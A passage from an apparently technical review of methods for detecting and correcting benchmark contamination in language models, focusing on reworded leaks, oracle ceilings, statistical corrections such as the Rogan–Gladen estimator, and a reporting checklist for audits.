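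The effect was much weaker for paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original. The next table compares the kinds of relative using the same loss-based score and intended false positive rate (5%).

| What the training data contained | Absent articles flagged |
|---|---|
| No relative of the article | 1.2% |
| A paraphrase with almost no shared wording | 10% |
| A natural near-duplicate | 88% |

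For an auditor who wants to know whether the exact text of a question leaked, these flags are false positives. Better calibration helps little. Even a test that used the actual score distributions with and without the exact text, and with and without relatives, had an AUC of only 0.74 for detecting the exact text. Detecting that some relative was present was much easier, with an AUC of 0.98.

An auditor looking for rephrased contamination would count a reworded copy as a true positive. Flags caused by near-duplicates are then useful evidence of exposure, although, like matches in a search of the training data, they don't show where the near-duplicate came from. Paraphrases are harder to find, because if the auditor has only the original wording, the 10% in the table is in effect the true positive rate for paraphrase exposure, which is not far above the intended false positive rate.

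In the same paraphrase experiment, the test had an AUC of 1.00 for detecting texts that appeared verbatim in the training data. A paraphrase in the training data would presumably be about as easy to detect if the auditor could query the model with its exact wording. An oracle that has the leaked wording could therefore detect far more than an auditor who has only the published question.

The size of this advantage depends on the training. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 for several passes on data with paraphrase families, the original wording was enough to detect whether a family was in the data, with an AUC of 0.89.

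## The ceiling when questions are reworded to expose or correct a score

An auditor can also reword the questions. If a model does better on a published question than on a new wording of it, it may have seen the published text. Replacing leaked questions with new wordings can bring the score closer to what it would have been without the leak. Both uses depend on how much of the model's gain from seeing a question is tied to the exact wording.

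### Three tests that compare wordings

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, compare a model's confidence on the two wordings. The model answers the original question and a reworded one, and the auditor then asks it whether each answer is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is its confidence, $c_i$ for the original of question $i$ and $c_i'$ for the rewording. If $\bar d$ is the mean of the differences $c_i-c_i'$ over $n$ questions and $s_d$ is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

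$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n}$$

The null hypothesis is that the true mean difference is zero or negative. The test reports contamination if the p-value is below 0.05.

To validate the test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on the answers to 1,000 questions from WMDP, a new benchmark on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The p-values were 0.00000006 and 0.0002 on those questions, and 0.92 and 0.75 on 400 questions the models had not seen. A sample of 100 questions was enough to detect the contamination in both models.

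PaCoST then tested ten open models on six popular benchmarks. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance. Seven remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. But PaCoST doesn't correct for difficulty. If the rewordings are slightly awkward, an uncontaminated model may also be less confident on them, and the test will wrongly report contamination.

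Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for difficulty by running about 20 other models on both sets of questions. From their scores, the auditor fits a curve $H$ that converts a score on the reference set into the expected score on the original benchmark. If $S_D$ is the audited model's score on the original and $S_R$ its score on the reference set, the estimated inflation is

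$$\delta=S_D-H(S_R)$$

The null hypothesis is that $\delta$ is zero or less. Resampling the questions and the reference models gives the p-value. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference set, which corresponds to 37% on the original benchmark. The model actually scores 72% on the original benchmark, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

The reference set can be a rewording of the benchmark, new questions of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same task. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models that they had contaminated on purpose. It detected 89% of the 46 models trained on the original questions when the reference set was a rewording, and 98% of all 61 when it was new questions. The best older detector found 85% and 70% of these groups, even with a threshold tuned on questions known to be clean.

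*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measures whether accuracy falls as a question's wording moves further from the original. It uses benchmarks in which a model turns a plain-language question into an SQL database query. GPT-5 wrote ten rewordings of each question, and the researchers ranked them by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original's. For each rank, they calculated the change in accuracy from the original wording.

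The test statistic is Kendall's τ, which is −1 if accuracy falls with every increase in rank and 0 if there is no trend. The null hypothesis is that rewording does not affect accuracy. The table shows averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Released | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

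The trend is strongest on the oldest benchmark, which has had the most time to enter training data. On Spider, every model lost at least 10 points on the most distant rewordings. Safarzadeh and colleagues note that this evidence is only correlational, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and style.

One of their examples shows how a rewording can affect a model's answer without contamination. A Spider question asks for "distinct countries", and its rewording asks for "unique countries". Given the rewording, the model left out the SQL command DISTINCT. The original question contains the name of the command, so it may be easier even for a model that has never seen the question.

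Models can also fail an original question but answer its rewording correctly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) finds many such cases and concludes that sensitivity to wording can look like contamination. The net difference in accuracy between the two wordings is therefore more informative than individual failures. Suppose a model answers 50 of 500 questions correctly only in the original wording and 40 only in the new one. Its accuracy is 2 points higher on the original wording, with a standard error of 1.9 points. This is weak evidence of contamination, even though 50 questions look memorized when considered individually.

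### What a null result rules out

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) introduced *MATHCONSTRUCT*, a set of 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object with given properties, such as a matrix. To check for contamination, they had GPT-4o reword the problems and compared 12 models on both versions, following the ConStat approach. The scores matched closely except for o1-mini, which scored 4.0 points (±3.6) higher on the originals.

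That gap would be statistically significant in a single test, but not after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests. If all 12 models were clean and the tests were independent, at least one would cross the 5% threshold 46% of the time. Balunović and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably minimal.

The margin of error covers two standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.8 points. By a rough calculation, the corrected test would detect o1-mini's gap 80% of the time only if the gap were more than 6 points. The result makes a large advantage from the published wording unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against contamination from rephrased questions.

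### When the leaked text was a rewording

If a model trained on a rewording of a question, the published text and the auditor's new version may both be unfamiliar to it. It can then do equally well on both, even if the leak has raised both scores. Dekoninck and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, show how much inflation a comparison of the two versions can miss. The table gives inflation in percentage points.

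| Model | Training text | Measured inflation | Estimate from rewordings | Estimate from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original questions | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Reworded questions | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Phi-2 | Original questions | 36.0 | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| Phi-2 | Reworded questions | 20.0 | −4.1 | 22.3 |

The third column is the gap in scores between the half of the benchmark used for training and the other half. For both models trained on rewordings, comparison with rewordings gave a negative estimate of inflation. This could happen if the auditor's rewordings were closer to the training text than the originals were. Comparison with new questions gave estimates within about 5 points of the measured inflation.

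The same thing happened with lighter exposure. After one pass over reworded questions mixed with ordinary instruction data, Llama 2's measured inflation was 20.7 points. The estimate was −4.5 points from rewordings and 25.7 from new questions.

Even when a model had trained on the original text, comparison with rewordings revealed only about half of the inflation for Llama 2 and 42% for Phi-2. The rest remained when the questions were reworded. This may be why the rewording test found no contamination in any of the 20 reference models, while comparison with new questions found five cases of contamination, ranging from 3 to 8 points.

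New questions have a limitation too, because they can't reveal gains that carry over to unseen questions, as in the MuSR experiments. The measured inflation in the table excludes any such gains.

Detectors that look for exact recall also do worse on paraphrases. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) tested two existing detectors on Qwen2.5-Math, and their scores on paraphrased datasets were at most about half their scores on the originals. Changing a question's content may work better than changing only its wording. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), models that answer questions about images scored higher on the original questions after training on paraphrases, and a test that altered the meaning of the questions still detected the contamination.

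### Comparing three wordings

An oracle with access to the training wording can compare the model's accuracy on that wording with its accuracy on a fresh one. The comparison could use three versions of each leaked question: the original, the training wording and a fresh wording. The figures below are invented to illustrate this design. Both models answer the same leaked questions, and the contaminated model trained on the second version.

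| Wording | Clean model | Contaminated model | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Training wording | 49% | 80% | 31 points |
| Fresh wording | 48% | 60% | 12 points |

An ordinary auditor compares the original wording with the fresh wording and finds a 2-point gap. The clean model has the same gap, so the auditor sees no sign of contamination. The oracle compares the training wording with the fresh wording and finds a 20-point gap, against 1 point in the clean model. The 19-point difference is clear evidence of exposure.

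If $C$ is the contaminated model's accuracy, $B$ the clean model's, and the subscripts $T$ and $F$ stand for the training and fresh wordings, the oracle's contrast is

$$W=(C_T-C_F)-(B_T-B_F)=(C_T-B_T)-(C_F-B_F)$$

The second form shows that $W$ is the inflation on the training wording minus the inflation on the fresh wording, so any gain that applies equally to both cancels out. In the example, $W$ is 19 points, but the published score is inflated by 12. Measuring that inflation requires the clean model's score on the original questions.

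$W$ estimates how much a comparison of accuracies could reveal if the auditor guessed the leaked wording exactly. It is not a proven ceiling, because a more distant fresh wording might give a larger gap, and a test of confidence or word probabilities might detect exposure that does not change any answers.

Results from Chai and colleagues allow this calculation for real models. They fine-tuned three models on data that included each leaked question three times in its original wording, so the original wording is also the training wording. They tested each model on those questions, on unseen paraphrases of them, and on other questions from the same benchmark. The table shows the inflation in percentage points relative to a clean model trained on the same number of examples. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of common misconceptions.

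| Benchmark | Model | Training wording | Fresh wording | W | Unleaked questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mistral | 44.1 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| MMLU | Llama 3 | 34.5 | 33.6 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral | 68.9 | 72.2 | −3.3 | 59.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 | 51.2 | 51.4 | −0.2 | 47.6 |

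Knowing the training wording would hardly help detect contamination here. The leaks raised scores by 23 to 69 points, but at most 3.4 points of that increase depended on the wording. In a multiple-choice test, a model that has learned which answer goes with a question can recognise both when they are reworded. Wording had a much stronger effect in the GSM8K results above, so the ceiling for this kind of comparison varies widely between experiments.

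Comparing scores on leaked and unleaked questions would reveal most of the inflation on MMLU. It would reveal much less on TruthfulQA, because scores on the unleaked questions there also rose by 31 to 59 points.

### Rewriting leaked questions to correct a score

Rewording can also be used to correct an inflated score. *Inference-Time Decontamination* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses Min-K% to flag questions that a model has probably seen. GPT-4 then rewrites each flagged question until Min-K% no longer flags it, up to three times in all. For GSM8K, the rewriting changes the story, for example from eggs to candies, but is meant to keep the numbers, calculation and answer. For MMLU, it paraphrases the question and the answer options.

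The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on half of each benchmark. They also tried a version of their rewriting method that treats every question as leaked and rewrites it, and they describe the result as the method's upper limit. The first four rows of the table show the published accuracies, and the last three are calculated from them.

| | GSM8K | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked half, original wording | 40.1% | 87.5% |
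| Leaked half, flagged questions rewritten | 30.9% | 70.9% |
| Leaked half, all questions rewritten | 28.8% | 61.3% |
| Unleaked half | 18.6% | 53.6% |
| Detector's reduction as a share of the "limit" | 81% | 63% |
| Gap to the unleaked half removed using the detector | 43% | 49% |
| Gap to the unleaked half removed by rewriting everything | 53% | 77% |

On GSM8K, rewriting only the flagged questions lowered the score by 9.2 points, and rewriting all the questions lowered it by 11.3. The detector therefore achieved 81% of this "limit". But the score on the leaked half was initially 21.5 points higher than on the unleaked half, so rewriting the flagged questions closed only 43% of the gap, and rewriting all the questions closed only 53%.

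The MMLU detector looks worse by its share of the limit (63%) but better by the share of the gap it removed (49%), because rewriting every question worked better on MMLU. A high share of the limit can therefore mean either that the detector is good or that the limit is low.

The paper's headline reductions of 22.9% and 19.0% are relative to the inflated scores. They correspond to 9.2 and 16.6 percentage points.

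### Why the limit can be too low or too high

Even with every question rewritten, scores on the leaked half were 10.2 points higher than on the unleaked half for GSM8K and 7.7 points higher for MMLU. This is partly because knowing the answer still helps after a question is reworded. A model that has learned to halve 48 and add the result to 48 can do the same calculation when the question is about seashells instead of hair clips. On MMLU, the rewriting keeps the names and numbers that identify a question.

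Accuracy on the unleaked half may also be too high a baseline. Before the training, Llama 2 scored 12.6% on GSM8K and about 46% on MMLU. Its accuracy on unleaked questions then rose by 6 points on GSM8K and nearly 8 on MMLU. If the gain is measured from the starting scores, rewriting every question removed about 41% of it on GSM8K and 63% on MMLU. Without a matched clean model, we can't tell how much of the rise on unleaked questions came from the leak.

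Rewriting can also overcorrect a score if it makes questions harder. The prompt for rewriting MMLU questions with GPT-4 includes an example question about when the Renaissance took place. In the reworded version, the option "The Late Middle Ages" becomes "The historic era just before the Renaissance", and the option for classical antiquity becomes "The period marking the transition from the Middle Ages", which is now arguably the best answer.

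Errors can also build up over several rounds of rewriting. In one GSM8K problem, 20 chickens each eat three cups of feed a day, or 60 cups in all. By the third rewrite, a man prepares 3 kilograms of food a day for his 20 parakeets, but they eat 15 kilograms in the morning. The problem no longer makes sense, though the expected answer is still 20.

Zhu and colleagues checked the difficulty of the rewritten questions by giving them to the original Llama 2. Its accuracy changed from 12.6% to 13.3% on GSM8K and from 45.7% to 44.0% on MMLU, so the rewritten questions were about as hard as the originals on average. This check appears to cover the version of the method that rewrites only flagged questions. When the method treats every question as leaked, no rewording can pass the detector, so each question presumably goes through all three rounds of rewriting and has more chances to become harder.

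The results for Mistral and Phi-3, whose training data is unknown, are therefore hard to interpret. On MMLU, rewriting only the flagged questions lowered Mistral's accuracy by 2.8 points and Phi-3's by 4.9, while rewriting every question lowered them by 10.1 and 11.5. The larger drops could mean that the detector missed many leaked questions, or that the rewritten questions were harder. Giving the same questions to a matched model that hadn't been trained on the benchmark would separate the two effects.

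### Missed leaks and the inflation that remains

Chai and colleagues ran Inference-Time Decontamination on models they had contaminated themselves. On the leaked MMLU questions in the table above, it reduced score inflation by only 0.6 points for Mistral, 0.7 for Qwen2.5 and 3.5 for Llama 3. On TruthfulQA, it had no effect on Mistral or Qwen2.5 and reduced Llama 3's inflation by 4.3 points. The reductions may be small partly because the method missed some leaked questions, but a perfect detector would probably not have helped much, because the models did almost as well on paraphrases as on the leaked wording.

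Filtering gives missed leaks more weight than rewriting does, which is why so much inflation remained in the earlier filtering example when a large fraction of the questions had been exposed. Chai and colleagues measured the same pattern in a model contaminated with MMLU and concluded that filtering needs an extremely low rate of missed leaks.

Rewriting keeps every question, so missed leaks don't gain weight, but the leaked questions that the detector finds may stay inflated. Let $s$ be the share of inflation that survives rewording. With exposed fraction $\alpha$, true positive rate $T$, and accuracies $a_0$ on clean and $a_1$ on leaked questions, the inflation left after rewriting is

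$$\alpha(a_1-a_0)\big[(1-T)+Ts\big]$$

The first term in the brackets comes from missed leaks and the second from rewritten ones. The formula assumes that rewriting does not change difficulty and that accuracy is as inflated on missed leaks as on the others. The next table reuses the illustrative values from the earlier filtering example: accuracies of 50% and 90%, a true positive rate of 86% and a false positive rate of 10%.

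| Exposed fraction | Left after filtering | Left after rewriting, s = 0 | Left after rewriting, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 points | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 50% | 5.4 points | 2.8 points | 11.4 points |
| 90% | 23.3 points | 5.0 points | 20.5 points |

If rewording removed all the inflation from a question, it would always be better than filtering. If it removes about half, as it did for GSM8K, filtering leaves less inflation unless most of the benchmark has leaked. Rewording still has the advantage of keeping all the questions.

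Missed leaks may also matter less than the formula suggests. In Zhu and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, the detector flagged 62.7% of the leaked questions, and the model got 51.3% of these right before any rewriting. Its accuracy on the whole leaked half was 40.1%, so it must have got about 21% of the unflagged leaked questions right. That is close to its 18.6% on the unleaked half, which suggests the leak had barely helped with most of the questions the detector missed.

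Other methods can remove inflation that survives rewriting. Chai and colleagues propose one that leaves the text unchanged and slightly alters the numbers that represent it inside the model, using a less contaminated model as a guide. It reduced the inflation on leaked MMLU questions to 0.7 points for Mistral, 11.5 for Qwen2.5 and 16.5 for Llama 3. The method needs access to the model's weights, so the limit for rewriting may still apply to an auditor who can only ask questions.

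More access doesn't guarantee a better correction. Another method in the same comparison changes the activity of neurons associated with memorized answers. It cut Qwen2.5's accuracy on the leaked MMLU questions from 90.5% to 41.6%, far below the clean model's 67.0%.

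## Reading a real detector's result against the ceiling

A detector may find few leaked questions because it is a poor detector or because the leak left little trace. An oracle test can help distinguish these explanations, but readers need to know what information the oracle had, how many leaked questions it found, how many the detector found in the same set, and how uncertain both figures are.

The two tests should also be compared at the same false positive rate, because the choice of measure can change which detector looks better. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), a black-box audit of recent models, reports both AUC and the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. An older method, SA-MIA, sometimes had a higher true positive rate than the paper's own method, although SA-MIA's AUC was close to chance.

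In the same audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a contamination score of 0.33 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 0.32 on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The 95% interval was 0.25 to 0.40 for DeepSeek but 0 to 1 for Claude, so Claude's score is too uncertain to be informative.

### Splitting the shortfall

Suppose researchers run three tests on the same leaked questions, all at a 5% false positive rate. The figures are invented.

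| Test | Leaked questions found |
|---|---|
| Detector under review, given the published wording | 12% |
| Best available detector, given the published wording | 20% |
| Best available detector, given the leaked wording | 60% |

The detector under review misses 88% of the leaked questions. A better detector with the same information would catch another 8% of the leaked questions, and knowing the leaked wording would add 40% more. The oracle misses the remaining 40%. A reader who saw only the first and last rows might blame the detector for the whole 48-point gap, but 40 of those points come from information that an ordinary auditor doesn't have.

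Some of that last 40% may still be detectable, unless there is separate evidence that the oracle's detector is close to the best possible.

For benchmark-level tests, Shihab and colleagues measure the same kind of shortfall by dividing a detector's efficacy by the separability to get the share of the available signal that the detector uses. In the earlier example with hard and easy questions, plain accuracy used 0.8/1.89, or 42%, of the signal.

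### When a detector beats the oracle

Suppose the oracle finds 120 of 200 leaked questions and a real detector finds 132. The detector finds 30 that the oracle misses and misses 18 that the oracle finds. The detector is ahead by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.4, so the difference could be due to chance. With 800 questions and the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.7 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

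If the difference is real, the detector may have a higher false positive rate than intended, or it may use observations that the oracle test did not use. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) gives a possible example of the second case. The model Phi-3-mini was about equally accurate on published science questions and on new wordings of them (59.5% and 59.8%). A test of its word probabilities, modelled on PaCoST, still showed higher confidence on the published wordings (p = 0.017). That result is not significant after correction for the paper's ten tests, but a detector that uses confidence could in principle beat an oracle that uses only accuracy.

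If a detector scores higher than the oracle with no more information and the same false positive rate, the oracle's score is not a ceiling. The true ceiling is at least as high as the detector's score.

### From flagged questions to an exposed fraction

The share of questions that a detector flags is not the share that leaked, because it includes false positives and leaves out missed leaks. If $q$ is the flagged share, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, then $q=\alpha T+(1-\alpha)F$. Solving for the exposed fraction gives

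$$\alpha=\frac{q-F}{T-F}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction when one language model grades another's answers.

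Suppose a detector flags 8% of 500 questions, with a false positive rate of 5% and a true positive rate of 12% on reworded questions. Then α is 0.03/0.07, or about 0.43. If both rates are known exactly, the standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}}{T-F}=\frac{0.0121}{0.07}\approx0.17$$

This gives a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.77. The next table compares this detector with an oracle that finds 60% of leaked questions, for the same α. The last column adds the uncertainty from estimating the true positive rate on 200 leaked questions and the false positive rate on 200 clean ones.

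| True positive rate | Questions flagged | Estimated α | 95% interval, rates known | 95% interval, rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.0% | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 | 0 to 0.93 |
| 60% | 28.6% | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.52 |

The weaker detector's estimate is much less certain because the formula divides by the difference between the two rates. Dividing by 0.07 multiplies any random error in the flagged share by about 14, while dividing by 0.55 multiplies it by less than 2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small.

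Many published intervals resemble the narrower ones in the table. Three of the four frequentist methods compared in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* treat both rates as known. The fourth allows for uncertainty in the rates but uses a normal approximation known to perform poorly. The last column of the table uses the same approximation, so its intervals are rough.

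A small set of clean controls can account for most of the uncertainty in a corrected estimate. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for test errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

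The rates also have to hold for the benchmark being audited. If the detector's false positive rate on this benchmark is 8% instead of 5%, the estimate of α falls from 0.43 to 0. If its true positive rate on the real leaks is 7% instead of 12%, the formula gives an impossible α of 1.5. An impossible value can result from chance or from using rates that don't apply to this benchmark.

### Four readings

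The table lists four combinations of ceiling and detector result.

| Result | What one can conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, no detection | Almost nothing about whether the benchmark leaked | Seek more access, such as the training data |
| High ceiling, no detection | Leaks of the tested kind and size are unlikely, but only if this detector also finds most planted leaks | If it finds few, use a better detector |
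| Detection near the ceiling | The model has probably seen some of the questions or close relatives of them, and a better detector would add little | Measure score inflation separately |
| Detection, but the controls failed | Nothing, because the detector may be responding to other differences between the texts | Replace the controls and repeat the test |

The second row depends on the detector's own power as well as the ceiling. Suppose an auditor puts the probability of contamination at 50%, then gets a negative result from a test with a 5% false positive rate. If the test has 90% power, the probability falls to about 10%. If it has 15% power, the probability falls only to 47%, even if an oracle would have had 90% power.

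### A negative result with a low ceiling

Opoku and Banahene published a negative result and evidence of what their audit could have found. They tested five open models on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, comparing accuracy on the published questions with accuracy on two new wordings of each. They also wrote 100 unpublished questions to measure how much rewording changes accuracy when models haven't seen the original. None of the ten model-benchmark combinations met their rule for reporting an advantage from the published wording.

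They then simulated how often the rule would report a known advantage. It detected a 10-point advantage in only 5% of simulated GSM8K audits and 11% of simulated ARC audits. The confidence interval for the accuracy gap alone would have excluded zero in at least 96% of these audits. The full rule is stricter because it also allows for uncertainty in the unpublished questions, and there were only 60 of those for GSM8K and 40 for ARC.

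They also contaminated four small models with 100 GSM8K questions each, in the published wording. Compared with accuracy on unleaked questions, accuracy rose by an average of 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on new wordings. An audit that compares the two wordings would find a gap of 6 points, missing an estimated 76% of the gain (95% interval 50% to 113%). One model, StableLM 2, gained 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the new ones, so its gap had the wrong sign.

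Opoku and Banahene provide an example of the first row of the table. They present their negative results as limits on how much the models gain from the published wording, and do not claim that the models are clean.

Another of their experiments shows that planted contamination can fail to raise accuracy. They leaked ARC questions with the letter of the correct answer, but their scoring method compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Training lowered accuracy on the leaked questions by 18 points. When they leaked the answer text instead, accuracy rose by 49 points relative to unleaked questions. Researchers who don't check whether a leak raised accuracy could mistake a failed leak for one that no detector can find.

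### When clean controls differ from the benchmark

Only 201 of the 335 audit outcomes in the study by Zarzecki and colleagues were correct. Some of the clearest errors involved clean controls that probably differed from the suspect questions in ways other than exposure.

The researchers applied LLM Dataset Inference, which compares a suspect set with an unseen one, to three sizes of OLMo 2. They used each benchmark's training split as the suspect set and its test split as the unseen set. The method flagged the training splits of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP at every size. OLMo 2 had trained on the GSM8K split but not on the other two, so three of the nine flags were right and six were wrong, and testing only GSM8K would have missed all six errors.

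Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits differ in difficulty, style or construction. The method did much better on four text collections with closely matched training and test splits, where it got 28 of 32 outcomes correct.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a language model write the clean controls. When that model was trained on only 2,000 texts, a classifier that never used the audited model could distinguish the controls from real text with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and the method got only 12 of 32 outcomes right. When the writing model was trained on nearly all of each collection, the classifier's AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method got 23 right.

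A text-only classifier is therefore an easy way to test the controls. If it can separate the suspect questions from the clean ones, a detector may be using the same differences. Shihab and colleagues found this problem in six of their own audits, where the seen and clean texts came from different collections and a text-only classifier reached an AUC of about 0.95. They still predicted the detectors' power accurately in those audits, so accurate power predictions do not show that a detector is responding to exposure.

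Benchmark authors could make good controls much easier to obtain. *Excess Separability* recommends that they hold out a random fraction of the questions when they build a benchmark, and release those questions separately or only to people who agree not to redistribute them. It also recommends adding a canary, a unique string that makes copies easy to find in training data. A reworded copy would probably lose the canary, so the held-out questions are more useful than the canary for detecting rephrased contamination.

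### A negative result for rephrased training data

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using language models to rewrite web text for training. They also released FinePhrase, 486 billion tokens of web text rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, FAQs and tutorials. Models trained on a mixture of such rewritten text and ordinary web text had higher average scores across 12 benchmarks than models trained on standard web collections.

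To check whether leaked questions could explain the gains, the team flagged every document that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark question.

| Training data | Flagged documents per billion tokens |
|---|---|
| DCLM, the web collection used as the main comparison | 365 |
| Rewritten text, average of four formats | 735 |
| Web text before rewriting | 841 |
| REWIRE, an earlier rewritten collection | about 1,900 |

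In the worst of the team's own configurations, the check flagged 5,991 of about 10.5 million documents, or 0.057%. Niklaus and colleagues call this negligible.

The result supports the view that verbatim copies are rare and that rewriting did not add more. Verbatim copies probably don't explain the gains. HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, accounted for about 30% of the matches, yet models trained on the rewritten formats did worse on it than the model trained on DCLM.

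The result is weak evidence about reworded questions, because ten-word matching caught none of the rewordings in the 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues. The pipeline is designed to reword text, so if the original web text contained benchmark questions, rewriting could hide them from the check while keeping their content. The drop from 841 to 735 could mean that fewer questions remained, or only that fewer remained in their original wording.

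A small share of documents can also hold a large share of a benchmark. A complete copy of a 1,000-question test set, with one question per document, would make up less than 0.01% of 10.5 million documents. The collection that leaked GPQA Diamond into Soofi S was about 0.05% of the data in its training phase. To judge the effect on a benchmark, readers need to know how many of its questions have a match, as well as how many documents do.

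The team has published the data and the software, so other researchers could easily start by rewriting the source documents that the check flagged and counting how many still match. If few do, the 0.057% figure is weak evidence of how many questions leaked.

Researchers could check more fully by planting reworded benchmark questions in the data, as in the retrieval test described earlier, and measuring how many the LLM Decontaminator finds. If they reworded the questions with FinePhrase's own software, the planted questions would have the same style as any real leaks in the collection. They could then run the LLM Decontaminator on the original FinePhrase data and use the measured error rates to estimate how many questions leaked. If it found many leaked questions, they could train matched models with and without the documents containing them to measure how much those documents raised the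 scores.

### A reporting checklist

Authors should report the following, and reviewers should ask for anything missing:

- The information and access that the oracle and the detector each had.
- The leaked wordings, the number of copies and the stage of training, with evidence that the leak changed the model's behaviour.
- True and false positive rates for both tests on the same questions, with intervals and the number of questions.
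- The result of the oracle's detector without the extra information.
- The source of the clean controls and the AUC of a text-only classifier on them. Opoku and Banahene recommend at least as many controls as audited questions.
- For a negative result, the smallest leak that the complete decision rule would usually detect. *Excess Separability* also asks for this detection floor.
- For an estimate of α, an interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates.
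- The number of models and benchmarks tested, and any correction for multiple tests.
- Whether the result concerns which questions leaked, how many leaked, or how much the leak raised the score.
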